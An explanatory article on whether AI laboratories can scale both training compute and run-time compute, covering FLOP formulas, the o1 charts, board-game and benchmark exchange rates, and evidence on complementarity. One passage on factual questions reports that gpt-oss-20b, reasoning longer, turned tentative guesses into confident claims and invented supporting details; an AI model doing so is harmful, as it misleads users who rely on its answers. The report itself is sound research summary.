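# Training compute and run-time compute: whether AI laboratories can scale both, and what could force a choice

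## Training compute, run-time compute and the claim that their gains can be combined

Training compute is the computing power used to produce a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. Run-time compute, which many papers call inference compute or test-time compute, is the computing power the finished model uses each time it produces output. Researchers measure both in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. More of either can make an AI system more capable. It is less clear whether a laboratory can keep increasing both, or whether chip design and limits on money, machines and electricity force it to choose.

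### How training works, and how a finished model can use more compute

Training starts with pre-training. The laboratory has the model predict each next token (a unit of text about as long as a short word) across trillions of tokens, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts difficult problems, often in mathematics or programming, and an automatic check or another model scores the attempts. The laboratory then adjusts the parameters to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. The compute used to generate these attempts, called rollouts, counts as training compute. *How far can reasoning models scale*, from the research institute Epoch AI, attributes the skills of "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 to reinforcement learning.

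A model's parameters are fixed after training, but the compute used to produce an answer can still vary greatly. The simplest way to use more is to let the model write a longer chain of intermediate steps before it answers, since each extra token requires another pass through the parameters.

Another way to use run-time compute is to have the model make several attempts and choose among them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reports results on the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school mathematicians. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74%. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and ranking 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. The selection method can make a large difference. In the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions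 per problem, a version of o1 with further training in programming scored 213 points when OpenAI selected submissions using tests and a scoring function. Random selection would have scored about 156. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 without any selection, which is above the gold-medal threshold.

Search chooses among steps before an answer is finished, instead of among finished answers. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had a network that estimated, for any position, which moves looked promising and who would probably win. Before each move, the program called that network thousands of times to follow likely moves and replies. Examining more positions used more run-time compute. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) reports that, for programs that play the board game Hex, the quality of play rose along an S-shaped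 curve with both training compute and the size of the search.

### What training and running cost

Two approximations make the costs comparable. Both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- run-time compute ≈ 2 × N for each token processed

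The 2 comes from the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation, in which each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training requires this forward pass and a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error and takes about twice as much compute. The total is therefore 2N + 4N = 6N per training token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, calculated its compute figures in the same way. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses the formula and, for reinforcement learning, adds the compute used to produce rollouts.

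N needs some care, because the number of parameters a model stores can be quite misleading about the compute needed to run it. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training, counts only the active parameters, those that a given token passes through. Looped models send a token through the same layers several times, so *Closing the Loop* (2026) counts those layers once per pass. With four passes, its looped model uses 1.4 times as much compute per training token as an ordinary model that stores 2.7 times as many parameters.

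The formulas also leave out most of the compute used for attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. This compute grows with the length of the text. In Kaplan and colleagues' approximation, its ratio to the 2N term is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token). For a width of 10,000, a context of 1,000 tokens adds less than 1%, whereas 30,000 tokens add 25%. The 2N rule therefore gives a very good estimate for short exchanges but somewhat underestimates the compute for long chains of reasoning.

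Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Running it takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so serving it to customers has used as much compute as training after 45 trillion tokens. Under the two formulas, the break-even point is three served tokens for each training token, whatever the model's size.

How soon a company's run-time compute matches the compute of the training run depends on how much the model writes. 45 trillion tokens are enough for 90 billion customer exchanges of 500 tokens each, but only 900 million if the model reasons at length and uses 50,000 tokens per exchange. A question that gets 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each uses 2 × 10^18 FLOP, and 4.5 million such questions would use as much compute as the whole training run.

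Villalobos and Atkinson accordingly separate the compute for running a model once, which is tiny compared with training compute, from the compute for all runs over the model's lifetime, which often exceeds training compute. More compute per answer makes the answer better, but a laboratory has to pay for compute per answer multiplied by the number of answers. The same number of FLOP can also cost different amounts, because a chip reaches different shares of its peak speed in training, in reading a prompt (prefill) and in writing the reply (decode).

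### The o1 charts

The hope that a laboratory can combine the gains from training and run-time compute comes largely from two charts that OpenAI published with o1 on 12 September 2024. Both plotted o1's accuracy on AIME problems, with one attempt per problem, against compute on a logarithmic scale. One chart showed "train-time" compute and the other "test-time" compute, and accuracy rose in a nearly straight line in both. OpenAI wrote that performance improved consistently with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking.

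The horizontal axes had no numbers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord used the charts and a later version with relative figures to work out that each axis spans about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with more training compute and from about 20% to 80% with more run-time compute.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors. By Ord's readings, each ten points of accuracy took a little over twice the run-time compute on the right-hand chart and about four times the training compute on the left. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, warns that such charts make progress look better than it is, because a steady climb hides an exponential rise in compute. Plain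 repeated sampling, where a model tries again and again and keeps the best solution, gives a similar straight line between roughly 20% and 80% on several benchmarks, so the line on the right does not show how well o1 reasons. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so the straight stretch is presumably the middle of an S-curve.

"Train-time compute" in the left-hand chart very probably means reinforcement learning alone. Epoch AI argues this for a similar chart that OpenAI showed at the launch of o3. The earliest version of o1 on that chart used roughly one ten-thousandth as much compute as o3 but still scored about 25% on the AIME. If the chart showed total training compute, that score would be hard to believe, and OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 on badly incomplete pre-training. Ord roughly estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training compute of the first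 reasoning models. If that is right, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning barely changed total training compute.

Each chart varies only one input, so neither shows what happens when both rise together. People at OpenAI soon claimed that the gains can be combined. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), about a model improved mainly through larger pre-training, describes pre-training and reasoning as approaches that "will complement each other". Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, explained in an interview with the newsletter Big Technology that a model needs knowledge to reason with and cannot learn reasoning from nothing. Two months later, when it released o3, OpenAI (2025) reported a further order-of-magnitude increase in both training compute and run-time reasoning, with clear gains in performance.

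### The argument for having both

Spelled out, the hope is an argument with four premises.

1. The gains add. A model with more training behind it still improves when it gets more compute per answer, and a laboratory that raises both collects both improvements.
2. As a laboratory's budget grows, the division that buys the most performance puts more into training and more into running.
3. The same hardware can serve both purposes, so that capacity for one does not come at the expense of the other.
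4. The supply of chips, electricity and money keeps pace with what the two uses together demand.

If all four hold, a laboratory can have both gains and never face a hard choice between them.

In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This can be read in two ways. If training and run-time compute are multiplied inside the logarithm, doubling both brings twice the gain of doubling one. If they are summed, doubling both only doubles the total, and a laboratory could get the same gain by putting all the extra compute into either one. The claim that the gains can be combined depends on something like the first reading, which is equivalent to adding two separate logarithms.

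In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Ord offered an additive rule of thumb that sums the orders of magnitude of pre-training compute and 0.7 times the orders of magnitude of run-time compute. By this rule, a tenfold increase in both would be worth as much as 1.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute.

OpenAI describes the two inputs as complementary, which is a stronger claim than saying that their gains add together. Two inputs are complements if more of one raises the gain from the other, as when a better-trained model might make better use of a long chain of reasoning. They are substitutes if one can replace the other. The same two inputs can be complements over one range and substitutes over another. The argument above would still hold without complementarity, as long as one gain did not cancel out the other.

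The premises are also fairly independent. Gains might add in principle even if longer reasoning now adds little on customers' tasks, in which case the next increase in the budget should go to training. Machines might be fully interchangeable between training and run-time use, but still too few to scale both.

### Three meanings of "trade-off"

Much of the disagreement about whether training and running a model "trade off" comes from using the phrase for different things.

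A trade-off between training and run-time compute can mean replacing one with the other at equal performance. Villalobos and Atkinson use the term this way, for a developer who uses less compute for training and more for each run, or the reverse. The exchange rate is the number of orders of magnitude of run-time compute needed to make up for one order of magnitude less training compute. Ord's rule of thumb implies a rate of 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, so a model with a tenth of the training compute would need roughly 27 times as much compute per answer to perform equally well. The possibility of replacement is not evidence against combining the gains, because the formula in which the gains add also allows either input to replace the other.

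A trade-off can also mean dividing a fixed compute budget between the two uses. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives an example with 300 zettaFLOP (a zettaFLOP is 10^21 FLOP), of which 200 go to training and 100 to running the model. If 0.1 orders of magnitude more training compute lets run-time compute fall by 0.2 orders with no loss of performance, that swap brings training to about 252 and running to about 63, a total of 315. The opposite swap totals about 317. Both are more than 300, so 200 and 100 is the best division at this exchange rate. This trade-off exists because the budget is finite, and if the budget grows, both parts can grow with it.

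Finally, training and serving customers compete for the same chips. Even a laboratory with a sensible long-term budget may have too few chips for both in a given month. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large and expensive model, it said it was considering whether to keep offering the model to outside developers in the long term, as it balanced support for current capabilities against building future models. The pressure grows as models use more compute per answer. Forethought points out that the chips used to train a model can afterwards run a great many copies of it at once, and that a hundredfold increase in run-time compute cuts the number of copies to a hundredth.

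The two uses can compete in this way even if neither could replace the other. A company whose customers only want short, easy answers that extra reasoning would not improve still needs machines to produce them. Conversely, a company with idle machines can swap training compute for run-time compute without taking anything away from its customers.

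## How much run-time compute replaces how much training compute

If a model with less training can match a better-trained one by using more run-time compute on each answer, the extra compute it needs is a measure of the gain from training. Researchers have estimated this extra compute for board games, for programming and mathematics, and more recently for reasoning models. The estimates vary considerably by task.

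### Curves of equal performance

On a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and compute per answer on the vertical axis, both logarithmic, a curve of equal performance joins all the combinations that reach the same score on some test. Where run-time compute can replace training compute, the curve falls from left to right, because a model with more training needs less compute per answer. The steepness of the curve is the exchange rate between the two, or how much a given percentage increase in training compute reduces the compute needed per answer.

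The trade-off curves bend, so a rate of exchange between training compute and run-time compute holds only near a given point. Epoch AI assumes a rate of one to one around the amounts of compute that developers currently use, and derives the best split of a budget from it. It adds that the trade "eventually breaks down" further from those amounts.

The trade-off breaks down because performance levels off when only one input grows. A poorly trained model has a best score that it cannot exceed however long it works, so the left end of the curve turns almost vertical. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, similarly notes that the spending needed to reach a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach that score at all. At the right end, run-time compute cannot fall below the amount needed to write one answer or, in a search, to examine one position. The curve therefore looks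 like an L with a sloping bend, and a developer can exchange one kind of compute for the other only along the slope. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) collects benchmark results for recent models, which also trace rough L-shapes, with a rate of about 1.4 on one science test.

The span of the tradeoff is the width of the efficient part of the curve. Villalobos and Atkinson count a stretch as efficient if the marginal exchange rate is better than 6 to 1 on a logarithmic scale. This is a very lenient standard, since saving one order of magnitude of one kind of compute can require almost six more orders of magnitude of the other.

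### A first measurement, in a board game

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gave the first measured rate of exchange between training compute and run-time compute. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves as it plays. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, had them play one another, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, with perfect play set at zero.

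Every program examined 64 positions per move during training, as *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) notes when it reuses Jones's data. Jones then retested snapshots of the programs on the 9 × 9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions, so any difference between retests of the same snapshot came from run-time compute alone. Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in run-time compute, until the search was down to one position. The base-10 logarithm of 15 is about 1.2, so the exchange rate was about 1.2 on a logarithmic scale.

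Jones was surprised that training compute and run-time compute could replace each other so easily, because he had expected improving play to take much less compute at run time. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them. The exchange rate relates multiples of each kind of compute, not absolute amounts, so whether a trade reduces total compute depends on how many moves the program plays after training.

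Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the experiment and found that the rate changes with the level of play. Among weak programs, it took a little over 1.6 orders of magnitude of run-time compute to replace one order of training compute. Near perfect play, it took about 0.7 orders, since 1.1 orders of run-time compute replaced 1.6 orders of training compute. Larger networks alone could not get closer than about 500 Elo points to perfect play, so programs needed more search to improve beyond that level. At perfect play there was no tradeoff, because a single combination of training and search required the least of both.

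Hex has simple rules, and the results might differ in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar growth of playing strength with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but it cites Jones for the trade-off between training and run-time compute.

### The trade for each technique

For other tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson drew on published results from language and vision models. Their 2023 estimates of the largest efficient trades, in orders of magnitude, were:

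| Technique | What the developer gains | Training compute | Run-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Cheaper running, for more training | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Pruning | Cheaper running, for more training | about 1 | about 1 |
| Search (Hex) | Either | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | Less training, for costlier running | 3 | 6 |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | Less training, for costlier running | 1 | 1.45 |
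| Chain of thought | Less training, for costlier running | no estimate | no estimate |

Overtraining means training a smaller model on more data than would minimise training compute. Its limits follow from the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. The law gives a language model's prediction error as

error = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

where N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. Reducing N makes each token cheaper to process, and increasing D makes up for the loss of quality. But even with unlimited data only the last term vanishes. The error stays at E + A ÷ N^a, so each level of quality has a smallest possible model. The trade also runs in one direction only. A model that follows the Chinchilla rule already reaches its quality with the least training compute, and making it larger would save none.

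Pruning removes parameters that contribute little. In the version that Villalobos and Atkinson analysed, the developer trains a network, sets the smallest 20% of its parameters to zero, resets the others to their starting values and trains again. Repeating this until a tenth of the parameters remain takes about 4.5 times the original training compute and cuts run-time compute tenfold. Larger networks allowed more pruning, but the data came from vision models that may have been too large for their training sets. Villalobos and Atkinson did not expect the same pattern in language models.

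For repeated sampling, they used results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. If any correct program among the samples counts as success, six orders of magnitude of run-time compute could replace three of training compute. They had low confidence in this figure because it extrapolates over twice the range of the data and a similar curve for Minerva, a mathematics model, levelled off. If the system has to pick ten programs to submit, the trade shrinks to 1.45 orders of magnitude of run-time compute for one of training compute.

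In Hex, the span from combining overtraining and search was close to the sum of their separate spans. Villalobos and Atkinson thought this was a special case. Overtraining and pruning both shrink the model, and search and resampling both run it repeatedly, so the savings within each pair would largely overlap. Leaving aside tasks whose answers are easy to check, they expected combinations to save at most two or three orders of magnitude of compute.

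*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) supports one such combination. It recommends that a developer who plans to sample many answers per question train a much smaller model on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Each sample then takes less compute, so the developer can draw more of them with the same amount of compute. The result held on eight tasks and after post-training.

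Looping, a newer way to spend run-time compute, has done less well. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) turned trained models into looped ones. For a model with 0.8 billion parameters, an ordinary version would have needed 1.18 times as many tokens to match the looped version after 5 billion tokens of further training. The looped version used between 1.16 and 1.25 times as much compute per training token, depending on how one counts, so it roughly broke even in training. It also uses more compute on every token it serves, and the gain did not make up for that.

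Chain of thought had no entry in 2023 because developers mostly either used it or did not, so there was no curve to measure. Reasoning models with adjustable thinking time now allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that, on three tests of science and mathematics, an ordinary model would have needed about ten times as much pre-training to match its reasoning counterpart. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude models range from 1 to 100 times. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch attributes about half of the gain to training and half to extended thinking, which multiplied the number of output tokens by 10 to 20. If half of a tenfold gain means a factor of about three, the exchange rate was between 2 and 2.6, clearly worse than in Hex. This calculation relies on Epoch's guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning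 training added.

The rate also depends on which part of training the run-time compute replaces. On Ord's reading of the o1 charts, matching the gain from 100 times more thinking would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, a rate of only 0.5. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that the returns to reinforcement learning are probably higher. Ord's figure covers only reinforcement learning, not total training compute.

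### A small model against one 14 times larger

Whether extra training compute or extra run-time compute works better for the same total depends on how much people use the model. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) used 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark to compare PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and the same amount of training data. The larger model gave one answer per problem. The smaller model either revised its answers several times or searched among solution steps that a second model scored.

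The large model takes 14 times as much compute to train and 14 times as much per token to run. To match the large model's total compute, the small model can multiply its run-time compute by M + 3(M − 1) ÷ R, where M is 14 and R is the number of tokens generated in use per token of pre-training. The formula includes a 3 because training takes three times as much compute per token as use. Snell and colleagues tried three values of R. The last two columns below are calculated from the formula.

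| Tokens in use per training token (R) | Small model's run-time compute, compared with one plain answer | Compared with the large model's answer | Small model wins if the exchange rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times | 18 times | 1.1 |
| 0.79 | 63 times | 4.5 times | 0.6 |
| 22 | 16 times | 1.1 times | 0.05 |

If the small model gives only a few answers, each can use a large share of the compute saved in training. As the number of answers grows, each share shrinks, until the small model gets barely more compute per answer than the large one.

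Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts. When use was light, the small model generally won on the three easier groups and sometimes on the fourth. When use was heavy, it won only on easy problems. On the hardest problems, extra run-time compute helped very little and the larger model was better. At Jones's rate of 1.2, the large model would have won in every row of the table, so replacing training compute on easy problems must have taken less run-time compute than in Hex. Snell and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of compute are not exchangeable one to one.

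The comparison somewhat favored the small model. The grouping by difficulty relied on the correct answers, and the compute total excluded the compute used to judge difficulty. The larger model also answered without revision or search.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later confirmed that small models can perform well in mathematics. With a well-chosen search method, a model with 3 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. As in the earlier study, the best search method depended on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem.

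The result changes when small models learn to reason at length from examples and have to handle a wider range of tasks. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one large model answer the same prompts with and without written reasoning, then trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one kind of answer or the other. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model that reasoned scored 55%, slightly above a 14-billion-parameter model that answered directly. But the reasoning models wrote 7 to 15 times as much text. At equal compute, larger models that answered directly were usually at or near the best result, and reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks and in models of at least 7 billion parameters.

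Boizard and colleagues' comparison of run-time compute is more informative than their comparison of training compute. Their training figures evidently cover only the training on these examples, since a 7-billion-parameter model could appear to need a fifth of the training compute of a 3-billion-parameter one. Including pre-training would make the larger models look more compute-intensive.

### Answers that can be checked

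The largest substitutions in the evidence, in which six orders of magnitude of run-time compute replace three of training compute, come from problems where a program can check the answer. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. The system therefore succeeds 63% of the time if an automatic test picks out a correct attempt, but only 1% of the time if it has to choose at random, which is no better than making a single attempt.

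Most real systems fall between these cases and use a learned scorer, which makes mistakes. Drawing more samples then also gives more chances to find a wrong answer that the scorer rates highly. Snell and colleagues trained a scorer on a published set of human judgements, but picking the best-scored of many samples was enough to exploit its errors, so they had to build their own training data. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar result in a simplified mathematical model, where drawing more samples beats training on more data if the scorer is good and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

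Checkable answers also help during training, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable score for each attempt. This may be why reasoning models improved so unevenly. Epoch AI found large gains on competition mathematics but barely any on a creative-writing benchmark or on guessing where a photograph was taken. Only about 10% of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement, but the share could well be higher among ordinary tasks, because benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with answers that are easy to mark. However, several reasoning models beat the much larger GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which tests open-ended, creative answers.

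A model may not be able to check its answer while it works, even if an examiner can mark it. In Boizard and colleagues' experiment, multiple-choice questions were the easiest to mark, but reasoning produced the smallest gain on them for the compute it used. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compared nine models on eight kinds of task, including calendar planning and navigation, and Microsoft Research reports that the gains from run-time compute varied by task and shrank as problems became more complex.

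### Facts the model never learned

Run-time compute most clearly fails to replace training compute when a model has to recall facts. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave factual questions to 14 reasoning models without the web or other tools, and varied how long the models reasoned. For most of the models, accuracy did not rise consistently with longer reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its score was almost the same.

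Longer thinking often led to more wrong answers, because the models attempted more questions that they could not answer. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, its share of wrong answers on one test rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes turned a tentative guess into a confident claim and invented details to support it.

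Zhao and colleagues explain the result with an argument from information theory. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, cannot be worked out from the question. A model without tools can only draw on what its parameters store about such facts, and more computation with the same parameters cannot add to it. If training left the fact out, no amount of run-time compute can replace the missing training compute, and the curve of equal performance is vertical at that point.

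The limit is less strict for questions that combine several facts, because extra thinking can help a model connect facts it already has. On one test of such questions, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points when its effort rose from low to medium, but nothing more at high, although it wrote more than twice as much. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics problems because they expected run-time compute to help most when a model has the necessary knowledge and the difficulty lies in drawing inferences. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that one to two orders of magnitude of run-time compute can generally replace about one order of magnitude of training compute, but they exclude tasks that require specific factual knowledge.

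## Whether more training makes run-time compute more useful

Extra run-time compute may help a well-trained model more than a poorly trained one, or it may help less because the well-trained model has less left to gain. The answer determines whether a laboratory that increases one kind of compute gets more or less benefit from increasing the other.

### Complements over one range, substitutes over another

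To state exactly when training and run-time compute are complements, write P(T, R) for a model's score with training compute T and run-time compute R per answer, and let T′ and R′ be larger amounts of each. The two are complements over that range if

P(T′, R′) − P(T′, R) > P(T, R′) − P(T, R)

The left side is the better-trained model's gain from the extra run-time compute, and the right side is the other model's gain. If the two sides are equal, the gains from training and run-time compute add. If the left side is smaller, more of one input reduces the gain from the other, as with close substitutes. Rearranging the terms shows that if more training raises or reduces the gain from run-time compute, extra run-time compute has the same effect on the gain from training.

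Whether more training makes run-time compute more useful can depend on how much run-time compute is used. Suppose extra training raises a model's chance of solving a task from 1% to 2% per attempt. If attempts are independent and a program can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success per attempt.

| Attempts | Success at 1% per attempt | Success at 2% per attempt | Gain from the extra training |
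|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 50 | 39.5% | 63.6% | 24 points |
| 500 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | under 1 point |

Going from 1 attempt to 50 adds 61.6 points for the better-trained model and 38.5 for the other model, so training and run-time compute are complements over this range. Going from 50 to 500 adds 36.4 points for the better-trained model and 59.8 for the other. The gap between them peaks at about 25 points, near 69 attempts, and then closes.

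The exchange rate, in contrast, barely changes. The better-trained model needs about half as many attempts whether the target success rate is 5% or 95%. A steady exchange rate therefore does not show whether two inputs are complements.

Without a way to recognise correct answers, the extra training would add only 1 point, however many attempts the model made. A user who cares about rare failures might interpret the last row of the table differently, because at 500 attempts the better-trained model fails about 160 times less often.

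### Evidence from public benchmark results

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla looked for the relationship in published results for commercial and open models. He matched scores and output-token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. His main charts cover four tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test, he sorted the runs into eight bands by token count, split each band by training compute in steps of half an order of magnitude, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

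Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million, or 14.4 times as many. By these figures, one order of magnitude of training compute substitutes for 1.16 orders of magnitude of run-time compute, not the 1.4 that Ruiloba Portilla gives. Both figures are within the range of one to two orders that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated, so Ruiloba Portilla's general conclusion still holds.

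Tokens are also a poor measure of compute when models differ in size. If the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, as under the Chinchilla rule, each token from the larger model takes about 3.2 times as much compute. The rate measured in FLOP would then be about 0.66. If the two groups of models differed less in size, the rate would be between 0.66 and 1.16. Most of the training figures for closed models are rough estimates, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges.

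The two inputs are complements if the gap between the curves for more and less training widens rather than narrows as the number of tokens rises. A higher score at every number of tokens is not enough to show this. The clearest test in his data compares gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. Both have adjustable reasoning effort, and the larger one took about nine times as much training compute.

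For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla measured how much a model's score rose per tenfold increase in tokens between low and high effort, though he calls this a gain per token. On SciCode, a test of programming for scientific research, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, where a model handles customer-service requests with software tools, the smaller model gained more.

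The larger model tended to have a bigger advantage on benchmarks that Epoch AI rates as harder, although the two rankings did not match exactly. This roughly fits the example with 1% and 2%. On a hard test, both models are at the low end of the curve, where training and run-time compute strengthen each other, while on an easy test the larger model has less left to gain. The evidence is thin, because each slope comes from two effort settings and the ratio can become very large just because the smaller model hardly improved.

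Ruiloba Portilla nevertheless concludes that run-time compute substitutes for training compute most effectively on harder, longer tasks, but his comparison suggests the opposite. If a small model gains little from extra tokens on a hard task, those tokens are a poor substitute for the training it lacks, so the result is better evidence that the two inputs are complements on hard tasks than that they are substitutes.

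### Experiments that vary both inputs

Published models differ in much more than their training compute, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Several experiments from 2026 partly avoid this problem by varying both training and run-time compute.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* fits one formula to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. The formula is the Chinchilla law plus one term, G ÷ k^g, where k is the number of samples and G and g are fitted constants. The loss here is the average negative logarithm of the chance that at least one sample is correct. No term combines k with the number of parameters or training tokens, so extra samples reduce the loss by the same amount for every model. But reducing the loss by a fixed amount multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor, so more training makes extra samples more useful when the gain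 is measured in percentage points. If extra samples raise one model's chance of success from 5% to 10%, they would raise a better-trained model's chance from 20% to about 40%.

When the researchers fitted this formula to 85 of the models, it predicted the results of the other 21 with a relative error of 2.8%. An alternative that modelled accuracy directly had an error of 8.4%. But all the models were small, and on six of the eight tasks even the best model solved fewer than 15% of the problems under the compute limits of the main comparison. One would expect complementarity at such low success rates. The researchers also counted a problem as solved if any sample was correct, which assumes perfect checking.

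Reinforcement learning can instead make run-time compute less useful. *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) compares models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Within 8 attempts, a model trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method solved 78.7% of the problems and the base model solved 63.8%. Within 128 attempts, the trained model solved 88.4% and the base model solved 91.4%. The extra attempts added 27.6 percentage points for the base model but only 9.7 for the trained one.

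A model trained with a modified method that explores more widely scored highest at every number of attempts, with 82.2% at 8 attempts and 92.9% at 128. That 10.7-point gain was still much smaller than the base model's. Training and repeated sampling were substitutes here, but using both gave the best result.

One explanation is that reinforcement learning makes a model better at some problems and worse at others. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) describes this training as shifting probability among solution strategies that many problems share. In this account, once strategies have specialised, any update that raises success on single attempts must lower success on some problem. If the losses reach the hardest problems, the base model overtakes the trained one when both get enough attempts.

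*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) also attributes such reversals to a redistribution of success across problems, and argues against reading them as an absolute limit on what the base model can learn. The paper describes a proposal by Zhou (2026) about problems that a model rarely solves. If none of the few rollouts for such a problem succeeds, the training has no success to reinforce.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses chess experiments to separate the effects of pre-training and reinforcement learning. The researchers pre-trained language models on human games and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, testing 36 combinations of the two stages. Reinforcement learning substantially raised the success rate with one attempt. With 16 attempts, it left the larger models' success rate nearly flat or slightly lower, and extra pre-training often helped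 more than spending the same compute on reinforcement learning.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model was already likely to make. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Extra attempts help little when a model has become more likely to repeat the same mistake.

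Results were more favorable on programming contests. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance on contest problems and drew up to 256 programs per problem. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved about 20% of the problems with one attempt and just under 60% with 256. Afterwards it solved about 38% and 73%. The extra attempts therefore added about 39 points before training and 35 after, so training only slightly reduced the gain from sampling. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning has more chance to discover new strategies on programming problems because they have many possible solutions.

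Training can also prepare a model for a particular way of using run-time compute. In the same study, the model wrote a program, then checked and revised it over up to 16 rounds, in up to 16 parallel threads. One version had learned to write and check programs in separate stages of training, and another had practised the whole procedure. On a single attempt, the separately trained version scored 38% and the version that had practised the procedure scored 34%. The second version caught up at about 2 million tokens per problem and finished at 61%, compared with 60% for the first. The final lead is small, but practising the procedure raised the gain from run-time compute from 22 points to 27.

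### Where the gains level off

If a model's score stops rising with more run-time compute, only better training or a better method of using that compute can raise it further. Ruiloba Portilla found such plateaus among the models released in every half-year he examined. When he plotted scores against tokens, the curves for newer models were higher, and on most tests the best scores came at larger numbers of tokens than for older models. The slopes of the curves showed no consistent trend.

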